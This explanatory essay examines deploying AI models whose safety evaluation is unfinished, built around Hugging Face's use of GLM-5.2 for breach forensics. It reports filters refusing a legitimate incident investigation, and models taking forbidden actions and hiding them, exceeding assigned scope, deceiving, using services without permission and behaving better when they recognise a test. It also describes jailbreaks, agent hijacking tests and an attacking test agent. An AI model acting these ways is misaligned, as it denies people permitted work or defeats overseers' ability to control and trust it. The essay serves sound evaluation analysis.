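# Deploying an AI model before its safety evaluation is finished, when no alternative is left

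## The decision and a real case that comes close to it

AI developers usually test a new model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards before releasing it. If testing stops early, the usual response is to wait until it is finished. Waiting is harder to justify when the need is urgent, every other tool has failed, and the only model left has not been fully tested. A developer, customer or government can face this decision, though few are publicly known to have done so. The closest well-documented case dates from July 2026 and involves Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for download.

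### Hugging Face and GLM-5.2

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its production systems. The security team used AI to read the log of the attack, which held more than 17,000 events. The team needed to rebuild the timeline, find out which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it began with frontier models, the most capable on the market, which their developers host and sell access to. The team had to send those models large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". A newsletter item, *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, names the models as Claude Opus and Fable, from the American company Anthropic.

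The team then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run it without asking the developer. Hugging Face ran GLM-5.2 on its own infrastructure and reported finishing in hours an analysis that would usually take days. This is the company's own estimate, and nobody timed a second team doing the job by hand. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in the log inside the company's environment, a benefit the team had not been looking for.

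"Hours instead of days" implies that people could still have read the log, but in days. So the claim that nothing else was available means that nothing else was fast enough while an intruder's access still had to be traced, and a claim of that kind needs checking before anyone relies on it.

Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model that they can run themselves "vetted and ready before an incident". It added that this was no argument against safety measures on hosted models. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reported that security chiefs wanted a vetted open-weight model held in reserve, much as companies keep an incident-response firm on retainer. The SANS Institute, which trains security staff, also said that the fallback should be a tested model and that an exception process does not count as one.

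An approved route to a hosted model existed, but Hugging Face did not have access to it on the day. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that it had brought the company into its trusted access programme. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains that the programme lets defenders use OpenAI's frontier models without the restrictive filters. If Hugging Face had enrolled a month earlier, it might not have needed GLM-5.2.

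### What the public could know about GLM-5.2 by then

Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 on 16 June, about four weeks before the incident. The developer's page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, is about coding and long tasks. For example, it lists a score of 81.0 on a command-line benchmark, against 85.0 for Claude Opus 4.8. It includes no results from safety tests. NVIDIA, which also offers the model, listed the size of the model's training data and how it was collected as undisclosed, and told customers to test the model further on data from their own use before deploying it.

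Outsiders had also tested the model, but mostly for skill. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported on 25 June that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found it about as good as leading American models at investigating attacks and discovering vulnerabilities. These findings were good evidence that GLM-5.2 could do the job Hugging Face later gave it, but they provided little evidence about its safety. Around the same time, eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* advised buyers to treat it as "a model to evaluate". The article said its best near-term uses were in security analysis under human supervision, and that independent tests of its ability to build exploits were not yet available.

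The fuller evaluations came out just too late for the responders to use. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished its assessment on 8 July but released it only on 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's disclosure (CAISI, 2026). Irregular, a private security lab, published its tests on 16 July. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a comparison on 16 July at the earliest, since it refers to Kimi K3, a Chinese model released that day. As far as the public record shows, the responders had capability scores but no safety evaluation. Hugging Face mentions no checks of its own in the disclosure, though its team may well have made some.

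The missing results would probably not have changed the choice. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most openly malicious cyber requests but never refused on ten tasks that involved building a working exploit step by step. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models CAISI tested. Both findings are worrying because anyone can download the model. But the team wanted it precisely because it would analyse attack code, and their work did not involve biology.

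The finding that mattered most for this use concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that a model will read, hoping the model will follow them. Attack logs are an obvious place to plant such instructions. CAISI tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new attacks, the model seemed to hold out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. The tests simulated a workplace with emails, calendar entries and documents, so the results apply only partly to attack logs. Still, a careful responder would have wanted this result, and it went unpublished for nine days after it was finished.

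Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026) and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* would have helped less. Both measured how well the model carries out cyberattacks and placed it near American models from some months earlier. AISI warned against drawing conclusions from its results about abilities outside cyber.

### Where the case differs

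Hugging Face's choice was easier than the one at issue here because Z.ai had already released GLM-5.2. Attackers could get the model whether or not the responders used it, so the marginal risk (the risk a model adds to what other available models already pose) was close to zero. A developer with an unreleased model has to decide whether to create that risk.

The use was also narrow. One team ran the model on its own machines, for one task, and read its output. A bad answer could have misled the investigation, perhaps leaving a stolen credential active, which would have been serious for the company and its customers. But the harm had few ways to spread, unlike in a public release, where many people use a model for different purposes.

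No one had cut an evaluation short, either. Z.ai published no safety results, and CAISI completed its tests but had not yet released the results. An evaluation stopped partway leaves the decision-maker with partial results, which can be better than none but can also mislead. The case does share its order of events with the harder one. There was a pressing need, the first choice failed, and people then used a capable model whose safety they could not look up. The case gives little support to a developer who wants to release a new model.

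### What a safety evaluation is for

A safety evaluation is a set of tests that a developer or an outside body runs to find out whether a model can cause serious harm, or tends to. The tests are meant to catch serious defects while there is still time to fix the model, add safeguards or hold it back.

Testing what a model can do requires a different set-up from testing what it tends to do. To measure the most the American models could do, CAISI used versions with the outer layer of safeguards switched off. It switched that layer back on when it measured the safeguards, so that it was testing what an ordinary user would get. A capability test also depends on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability. AISI did no special elicitation on the open-weight models and says its figures probably understate their ability slightly.

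*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes three main methods for evaluating whether a model's weapons knowledge and hacking skill could be misused. Automated assessments give the model questions and multi-step tasks. In expert red-teaming, specialists act as adversaries and try to elicit dangerous behaviour. Human uplift trials measure how much better people perform a task with the model than without it. The paper calls the field methodologically immature and its assessments frequently opaque, so even a finished evaluation is weaker proof of safety than it sounds.

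Developers run many of these tests themselves and bring in outsiders for others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, describes a typical case. Irregular tested Beam's hacking ability on private challenges. The model succeeded on average in 43% to 60% of individual tasks, depending on the category, and completed none of the long scenarios from end to end. Reflection also ran 1,000 hours of red-teaming with the contractor Handshake and 500 with another, Mercor, on subjects that included biological and chemical weapons and child safety. This work continued throughout development, and Reflection used the failures from earlier rounds in training. A developer that stops such work early therefore learns less about its model and also leaves in it some faults that later rounds would have exposed.

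Governments also evaluate models, as CAISI and AISI did here, sometimes with the developer's help and sometimes by downloading the public weights. A developer usually publishes its results in a system card, which reports a model's tests, results and safeguards, or in a technical report that covers the same things, but Z.ai's page for GLM-5.2 is neither.

### The four options

Deployment means putting a model to use, whether inside a company, with chosen customers or with the public. Hugging Face's internal use of GLM-5.2 was therefore a deployment. The fallback is whatever people would use without the new model: an older model, a rival's model, other software, human labour, or nothing. Anyone facing an unfinished evaluation has four options.

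**Deploying fully** means releasing the model on the terms the developer would have chosen after a complete evaluation. The developer can still reverse the decision if it hosts the model. If it releases the weights openly, AISI points out, it permanently loses the power to monitor users, repair safeguards or withdraw the model.

**Deploying with limits** means giving the model to fewer people, or for fewer tasks and under closer watch. Hugging Face imposed such limits on itself. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the US government initially asked a developer, OpenAI, to restrict the release of GPT-5.6 Sol until the company could give assurances about its cyber safeguards. Limits are only as effective as someone's power to enforce them, so they suit hosted models and private machines.

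**Finishing the tests first** is another option, and Z.ai chose it for its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that the company would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the controls, and *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that vetted security partners took part. Moonshot AI combined this option with a limited deployment. It released Kimi K3 on 16 July but planned to hold the weights until later that month. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes the tests that the British and American institutes ran before the weights were due. A two-week delay is modest for most purposes, but it would have made this option useless to responders who needed a model within hours.

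Testing has risks too. The agent that broke into Hugging Face turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models in an internal test of their hacking ability, with their refusals deliberately reduced. More testing is usually the cautious choice, but only if the tester can contain the model.

One option is to do without the model and accept the drawbacks of the fallback. For Hugging Face, that meant analysts working through the log for days. This option is easy to overlook because it feels like a failure to act, but every argument for an exception depends on a comparison with it. Nobody can show that the risk of deploying the model is worth taking without knowing what harm would come from doing without it.

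### Rushed releases and failed tests

A company that ships early because a rival is about to ship also has an unfinished evaluation, but it could wait, and would mainly lose business by doing so. In the situation considered here, the harm falls on whoever has the need, and the developer can't prevent it by waiting. The two situations are easy to confuse. Within days of the Hugging Face disclosure, David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar, cited it as a reason not to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle, since limits were "only making ourselves less competitive". Sacks was arguing about a race between countries, whereas Hugging Face had described a blocked investigation and had expressly declined to draw a conclusion against safeguards.

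Releasing a model that failed its tests is also different from releasing one whose evaluation is unfinished, because the developer already knows the model has a defect. In June 2026 the US government blocked distribution of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after reports of a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. The government was responding to a reported flaw, not to a gap in testing. Urgency might conceivably justify using a model with a known fault, but anyone arguing for this would have to show that the fault does not matter for the intended use or that some safeguard contains it.

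The difference between an unfinished evaluation and a failed one is less clear when the evaluation stops after finding a problem. It is sensible to treat that result as a failure, however many tests remain, and to use "unknown" only for what nobody tested. What counts as a failure depends on the use. A model that never refuses to build an exploit has failed a test for general release, but the same behaviour may be acceptable, even necessary, on a forensic team's own machines.

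## What a shortened evaluation leaves unknown

How much remains unknown after a shortened evaluation depends on which tests were finished. Some tests are automated and take a few hours, while others require days of work by specialists, whom the developer must first recruit and brief. A developer that stops early will therefore usually have many automated results but few findings from specialists.

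### The parts of an evaluation and how long they take

Developers rarely publish a timetable for safety testing, but Anthropic's recent system cards give the length of several exercises. Anthropic described its tests of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it gave the model to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In September it published the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards. Later that month METR (2026), an independent organisation that tests how much AI models can do on their own, reported on Claude Opus 5.5. The times below come from these three documents, except the red-teaming hours, which come from the report on Reflection's model Beam.

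| Part | What happens | Published time |
|---|---|---|
| Automated benchmarks | The model answers fixed questions or does short tasks, and software scores it | Two hours per attempt on one RNA-design task, with eight attempts |
| Elicitation | Testers study the model's failures and improve its prompts and tools | None |
| Expert red-teaming | Specialists try to draw dangerous help out of the model | 1,500 hours of contractors' work on Beam |
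| Uplift trials | People plan a dangerous task on paper, with and without the model | 16 hours of work per person, within three days |
| Long agent tasks | The model works alone through many linked steps, such as an attack on a simulated company network | None for the model; one such attack would take a human expert over 10 hours |
| Alignment audit | Testers look for deception, sabotage and other unwanted tendencies | 24 hours for a first check before internal use, with further testing throughout the later stages of training |
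| Outside review | An independent body runs its own tests and questions the developer | 10 business days of access |

These figures cover only the exercises, not the time spent recruiting participants, writing tasks and grading answers. *Lab Behavior & Industry*, an unofficial wiki page and a weak source, mentions outside red-teaming engagements of 15 to 30 days. The dates for Mythos Preview give a better idea of how long a full evaluation takes. Anthropic's staff got the first version on 24 February, and the system card came out six weeks later, on 7 April. Some testing had already happened during training, so the full evaluation took longer than six weeks.

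Uplift trials are among the slow parts of an evaluation that are hard to shorten. In one trial of Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates but no weapons background wrote a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked each protocol for 18 errors, any one of which would have ruined the procedure. The 12 people who used Mythos Preview made 4.3 of these errors on average, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Six others had only the internet and did significantly worse than the Mythos Preview group. The groups were already small, and stopping after the first few participants would have left very few results to compare.

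Even a completed trial can be hard to interpret. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's results from two 16-hour exercises with 16 participants each. Most participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, yet in one exercise no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz accepts Anthropic's conclusion but doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

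If a developer stops its internal testing early, outside reviewers also have less information. METR, for example, based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It added a small number of its own tests.

### The tests most likely to go first

No developer has published a full account of an evaluation that it cut short. The best available guide is what developers leave out of evaluations for ordinary releases, when the only pressure is a busy schedule.

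Anthropic runs red-teaming and uplift trials on an earlier snapshot (a version of the model saved partway through training) because they take longer. It then uses automated scores to argue that the snapshot and the final model have similar abilities. For models that do not advance the frontier, it may skip uplift trials. Outside reviewers also tend to see early versions. METR (2026) recorded its observations of an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 on 23 September, and Anthropic released the model on 9 November.

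Under real pressure, a developer would probably cut trials with human participants first, followed by outside review and the longest agent tasks. It might also skip repeat tests on the final version. It would keep automated benchmarks because they are cheap and quick.

The quick tests often reveal the least about a very capable model. Mythos Preview solved all 35 hacking challenges that Anthropic ran from the Cybench benchmark in each of ten attempts, and Anthropic concluded that the benchmark was no longer very informative. The company did not run its older automated tests of AI research ability on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of them. A developer with only such results knows that the model is capable but not how far its abilities extend.

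METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 a minimal set of 38 hard software tasks, hoping to quickly find an upper limit to its abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set a limit from the tasks alone. METR still judged, partly based on information from Anthropic, that Mythos 5 probably could not fully automate research projects lasting several weeks.

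The later stages of an evaluation can also expose mistakes in the earlier ones. Late in its testing of Mythos Preview, Anthropic discovered that it had been at risk of underestimating the model's abilities and of placing too much trust in its monitoring of the model's written reasoning. If Anthropic had stopped a few weeks earlier, it would not have known about these problems with its early results.

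A statement such as "80% of the planned tests are complete" is nearly useless without the plan, because plans vary widely. The July 2026 *AI Safety Index* from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, graded nine companies on how they assess risk. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, while Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral each received an F. The grades reflect the judgement of seven reviewers, but they suggest that some developers' complete evaluations cover less than others' unfinished ones.

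### Why the errors make a model look safer

Incomplete testing mostly understates a model's danger, which makes the gaps harder to allow for than if it were equally likely to exaggerate it. One reason concerns what the model can do, and the other concerns how it tends to behave.

**Weak elicitation hides abilities.** Elicitation is the search for the set-up in which a model performs best. A poor prompt, a missing tool, too little computing time or a refusal can make a model score below its true ability. If the search stops early, the measured result may fall short of the model's best performance but cannot exceed it. External testers of Mythos Preview described their cyber results as a lower bound. The model's performance was still improving when it reached the limit on tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes), and the testers expected a higher limit to improve it further.

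Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is. Mythos 5.1 often scored poorly on biological tests because it refused to do them, so Anthropic took several scores from a "helpful-only" version, trained without the usual safeguards. Even that version sometimes refused. Preparing such a version and repeating the tests take time, and a hurried tester could easily mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge.

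A single high score may exaggerate the danger. METR thought that Anthropic might have trained Mythos 5.1 on tasks resembling one of METR's own, which would inflate the score. Anthropic also warned that its test of whether a model can evade DNA-synthesis screening could pass designs that would not work in a laboratory. Even so, extra elicitation will usually raise scores.

**Models that recognise a test may behave better in it.** Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. To measure it in Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator read the model's internal activity during automated alignment audits, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had influenced a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43%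 of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

The 43% figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved well only because it was under test. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, test recognition changed the model's behaviour. A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) provides some of the missing evidence. peralice gave Fable 5.2, the general-release version of the same model, a task designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. When peralice added one line telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%.

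peralice calls the result very tentative. It came from a couple of days' work and a single artificial task, and telling a model about a test differs from letting it work that out. But the drop is large, and it is in the direction that should worry an evaluator. The problem extends beyond one company. According to Constantin (2026), in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*, the Singapore laboratory Neo Research found that several Chinese models could recognise safety tests and adjust their behaviour, with Kimi K2.6 scoring 60% on its measure.

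A full evaluation is also less reliable when the model recognizes that it is being tested. The problem is worse for a shortened evaluation because the remedies take time: building more realistic tests, examining the model's internal activity, and watching what it does in real work.

### How much a clean result proves

If the testers finished one set of trials and saw no failures, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible.

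Let *p* be the share of uses in which the model fails, and let *n* be the number of independent trials, drawn at random from the same kind of use. Each trial goes well with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them go well with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*. So *np* is about 3, and

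*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the rule of three, if a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/300, or 1%. At that rate, a million uses would produce 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials cannot establish that. If the testers had stopped after 30 trials, the bound would be about 10%, or 100,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure.

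CAISI tried 31 times to hijack GLM-5.2 with known attacks and failed each time. Even if those attacks had been a random sample of the ones a user would face, the true success rate could still be as high as about 9%.

The same formula gives the number of trials needed for a 95% chance of seeing a defect at least once. For a fault that appears once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials. Anthropic found that early versions of Mythos Preview took forbidden actions and then tried to hide them in fewer than 0.001% of interactions. Testers would need at least 300,000 trials to have a good chance of catching that behaviour, far more than any human red team could run, so even a full evaluation would probably miss it. Cutting 3,000 trials to 300 matters most for moderately rare faults, which the longer test would probably catch but the shorter one could easily miss.

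The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. Three hundred prompts made by rewording 30 originals may provide little more information than the 30, because the model is likely to handle rewordings of the same original the same way.

#### When real use differs from the tests

Most importantly, the calculation assumes that real use resembles the tests. Many safety tests consist entirely of harmful requests, which make up a small part of ordinary traffic, so the failure rate across all uses should be lower than in those tests. But attackers keep trying prompts until one works and can then share it, so a weakness that random trials would almost never find can become a common failure within days.

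Real use also puts models in situations that the testers did not reproduce. Mythos Preview is the best-documented example. Anthropic was worried enough about the model to hold a 24-hour alignment review, its first of this kind, before letting staff use an early version widely. The model passed, but Anthropic later counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all of them with early versions. In one, a researcher asked the model to stop a single evaluation job, and it shut down every similar job on the server, including other people's. In another, it posted internal technical material on a public web page against the user's wishes.

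Anthropic has said that it did not know how much risk those versions posed when it first deployed them. The problem arose in long sessions on networked computers, which its automated audits had not simulated well. The company also observed that people give a more capable model harder work and supervise it less, so the risk can rise even as the model makes fewer mistakes. It eventually judged the risk manageable and changed the training. A longer review using the same audits might well have missed the problem too, so extra days of testing are of limited use without better tests.

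### Documented cases of short or missing evaluation

The public record contains complaints that testers had too little time and complaints that a developer published no results. Only the complaints about time are direct evidence of a shortened evaluation, since a developer may have run tests without reporting them.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing of some models to days. *Lab Behavior & Industry* gives the earlier norm as both months and weeks, so the size of the cut is uncertain. OpenAI responded that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation may speed up benchmarks, but it does much less to speed up trials with human participants. The same month, METR said that it had tested OpenAI's o3 in a relatively short time and with only simple supporting software, and that more work to draw out the model's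 abilities would probably have raised its scores.

Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* describes how AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, one that works across many requests, after six hours of red-teaming. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that external red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not properly test that version, so the public had an independent finding that the safeguards had failed but only OpenAI's account of the repair. For its later model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing and searched for new ones. Rerunning old jailbreaks is a sensible way to check earlier repairs, though it still leaves the checking to the developer.

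Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a system card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) point out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had committed at the White House in 2023 to publish reports on major new models, including their safety evaluations. Google replied that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but did not answer questions about whether the British or American government institutes had evaluated the model. It published the card later in April. Google may have done all the testing it planned, but customers could not see the results for several weeks.

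OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, with a system card for Thinking alone. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals*, Mahajan and a co-author (2026) argued that Pro was probably the best model in the world for several dangerous tasks and that, as far as they knew, nobody had tested its safety. They then added a prominent correction that weakened the claim, saying that Pro was probably the Thinking model with extra software that uses more computing power when it runs, and that OpenAI had handled its Pro models this way since o3-pro.

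OpenAI did not reply in the discussion. One commenter understood its position to be that if the underlying model is safe to release, so is anything built on top of it. That is reasonable for the model's tendencies, which the extra software may hardly change, but less convincing for its abilities, because more computing power can itself draw out more ability. OpenAI had acknowledged this with GPT-5, when it measured the Pro version's biological abilities separately because the added computing could raise scores and the ordinary version was already near a risk threshold. Mahajan and the co-author thought a catastrophe from GPT-5.4 Pro highly unlikely, largely because OpenAI hosts the model behind its own safeguards. It remained unknown how much more the Pro version could do than the one OpenAI had reported on.

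## Checking that no alternative is left

People often claim that nothing else was available without recording their reasoning. In the no-alternative test, someone lists the possible fallbacks and gives a reason for rejecting each one. The standard comes from American law on emergency medicines, under which a fallback counts only if it is adequate, approved and available. For an AI model, this means that the fallback can do the job well enough, the user is allowed to use it, and it can be running before the harm occurs. If even one fallback meets all three conditions, the claim is false.

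There is some good evidence from AI on how fallbacks disappear and what people use instead, mostly from cases where a government or developer withdrew a model. There is no well-documented case of anyone fully checking that no alternative was left before releasing a model whose safety evaluation was unfinished.

### What to ask of each candidate

| Candidate | Usual reason for rejecting it | What to check |
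|---|---|---|
| The previous model | It is less capable | Its results on a sample of the real work, and whether its developer still runs it or could restart it |
| A rival's model | Its filters, its terms or national rules prevent the use | Whether anyone asked for access, and what the answer was |
| A narrower tool | It does only part of the job | Whether that part covers the urgent need |
| Human staff | They are too slow or too few | The hours of work involved, and who could lend people |
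| A reduced service | Users will object | Which users would come to harm and which would only be inconvenienced |
| Waiting | The harm will come too soon | The expected date of the harm, and the days of testing left |

A fallback is adequate if it meets the need, even if the new model would do better. The new model has to meet the need too, or there is no case for an exception. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*, Anthropic's Fable 5 completed 16.1% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark meant to represent real remote work, to a professional standard. Although the older Opus 4.8 is a poor substitute on this evidence, with about half that score, Fable 5 also failed more than four-fifths of the projects. Anyone who needed one done reliably would have had to hire a person in either case.

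Permission to use an alternative can sometimes change before a test finishes. Hugging Face, for example, gained access to OpenAI's less restricted models within a week of disclosing its break-in. An alternative should therefore count as "not permitted" only if someone has asked to use it and been refused.

The fallback has to last only until the evaluation is complete. An older model or a team working overtime may be tolerable for three weeks even if it would be unacceptable permanently. Developers can often delay a release that long. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, OpenAI delayed parts of its development and release for several weeks to strengthen and test its protections.

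### What happened when two models disappeared

The clearest test of fallbacks so far came in June 2026. On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to trusted partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that on 12 June the government ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order the first known American use of export controls of its kind.

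Many customers could fall back on Anthropic's other models, which the order did not affect. GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 in its coding assistant the same day and told users that Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 were still available. The software company Cosmic automatically moved its customers' AI agents to Opus 4.8. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* recommended staying with the older model for most work even after Fable 5 returned. *Fable 5 ban* (2026), an article from the technology site The New Stack, also pointed businesses to new open-weight coding models from Cohere, Moonshot and Zhipu (also called Z.ai). These sources show which models customers could use instead, but only Cosmic reports an actual switch. Nobody seems to have published how many customers moved to each alternative or how much their work suffered.

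Anthropic's investigation also produced some evidence on whether other models were adequate. The government had acted on a report that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and have it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could all find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic was defending its product, but if the finding is right, a security team that needed this routine work done had at least three other models to choose from.

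The partners using Mythos 5 had a stronger claim that no alternative was left. Anthropic described it as better than any other model at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, so there may have been no equal substitute for the hardest searches. The government seems to have partly accepted this need. On 26 June it allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, about 100 according to Info-Tech Research Group's *Big 5 AI Vendor Roundup* (2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order.

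Fable 5 returned with a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Anthropic now sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of leaving the user without one.

### How one cause can remove several fallbacks

Fallbacks can also disappear when a developer retires a model, when filters block a legitimate request, or when someone discovers a security flaw. A list of six fallbacks is much less reassuring if one event could remove most of them.

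Digital Applied (2026), an agency that advises businesses on AI, argued that "a same-vendor fallback is not a fallback" because it shares the vendor's legal exposure. That would have been right if the order had covered the whole company, but Opus 4.8 kept running in June. Switching vendors might not have been enough either, because on 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request. It did not get approval for a broad launch until July. From 26 to 30 June, a customer seeking the newest model from either company could have faced restrictions from the same government, although GPT-5.5 remained on sale.

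Customers also struggle to predict when this will happen again. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration finalised its framework for frontier models in August but declined to publish it. Forrester's *Total Recall* warns that European and Chinese models carry their own export-control risks, and that Chinese models raise more direct concerns about state access.

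Related models may also share a fault. In *Deployment corrections*, a framework for restricting or withdrawing models after release, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) note that a developer may have to withdraw earlier versions too if it is unclear whether going back to one would solve the problem.

A shared cause of failure can make losing every fallback much more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of two fallbacks has a 10% chance of being unavailable when needed. If their failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. If half of each fallback's risk instead comes from a single event that has a 5% chance of happening and disables both, the chance of losing both rises to slightly more than 5%, even though each fallback is as reliable as before.

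### When the predecessor is still in service

OpenAI had a much easier decision in September 2026. On 28 September, the company confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond its assigned task without checking back. According to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the model also tried to hide what it had or had not done and used outside services without permission.

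Users still had GPT-6 Astra, released earlier that month, and the newer GPT-6 Sol and Luna. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had reported that the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, an area where GPT-6.1 fell short. GPT-6 Astra still carried a risk, since it was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "critical" threshold for cyber ability, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). But OpenAI had tested it and built safeguards for that risk.

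Cancelling GPT-6.1 meant giving up a model that OpenAI had expected to be much better at working without human help, but no one is known to have had an urgent need that only GPT-6.1 could meet. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing such a model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail. The comparison is persuasive partly because most buyers can keep driving the car they have. GPT-6.1 had also failed its tests, so we can't infer from its cancellation what OpenAI would do if an evaluation were unfinished and it had no earlier model to offer.

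### When the developer removed the alternative itself

A developer might retire its older models, move every customer to a new one, and then argue that the new model has to stay in service because no alternative is left. No developer is publicly known to have used this argument to justify an unfinished evaluation, but companies do retire models on their own schedules.

The claim that no alternative is left may be false. A developer that has kept the old model's weights can usually run it again, so the old model counts as an alternative until someone shows how long a restart would take and why that is too long. If the old model really is gone, the customers' need is real even if the developer caused it, and a hospital should not lose a service because its supplier planned badly. But the developer should pay for the extra monitoring and human cover that the exception requires, and it should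 not be able to use the same excuse twice.

### "A rival will release something worse"

This argument can be serious, and some companies' safety policies allow for it. A developer might have good reason to expect a rival to release an equally capable model within weeks, with weaker safeguards and open weights. Delaying its own model would then prevent little misuse, because attackers could use the rival's. It would also deprive defenders of a better-protected tool and, over time, send customers and money to a less careful company. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to be ready to withdraw models, but they acknowledge that developers who put safety first may fall behind those who don't.

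Events in June gave the argument some support. *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) suggested that the order could boost the adoption of open models, including Chinese ones. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 four days after the order. Tech Brew's *Anthropic’s top models are back* reported that, by the time Fable 5 returned, a Chinese model had matched a top American one on key cybersecurity benchmarks.

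Even so, the argument does not show that there is no alternative. If the rival's model can meet the need, a fallback exists or soon will. If it cannot, the developer's model would give users, and possibly attackers, abilities they could not get elsewhere. The rival's model may be capable enough but too dangerous to use, but making that case means claiming that the developer's own model is safer, and an unfinished evaluation is poor evidence for that.

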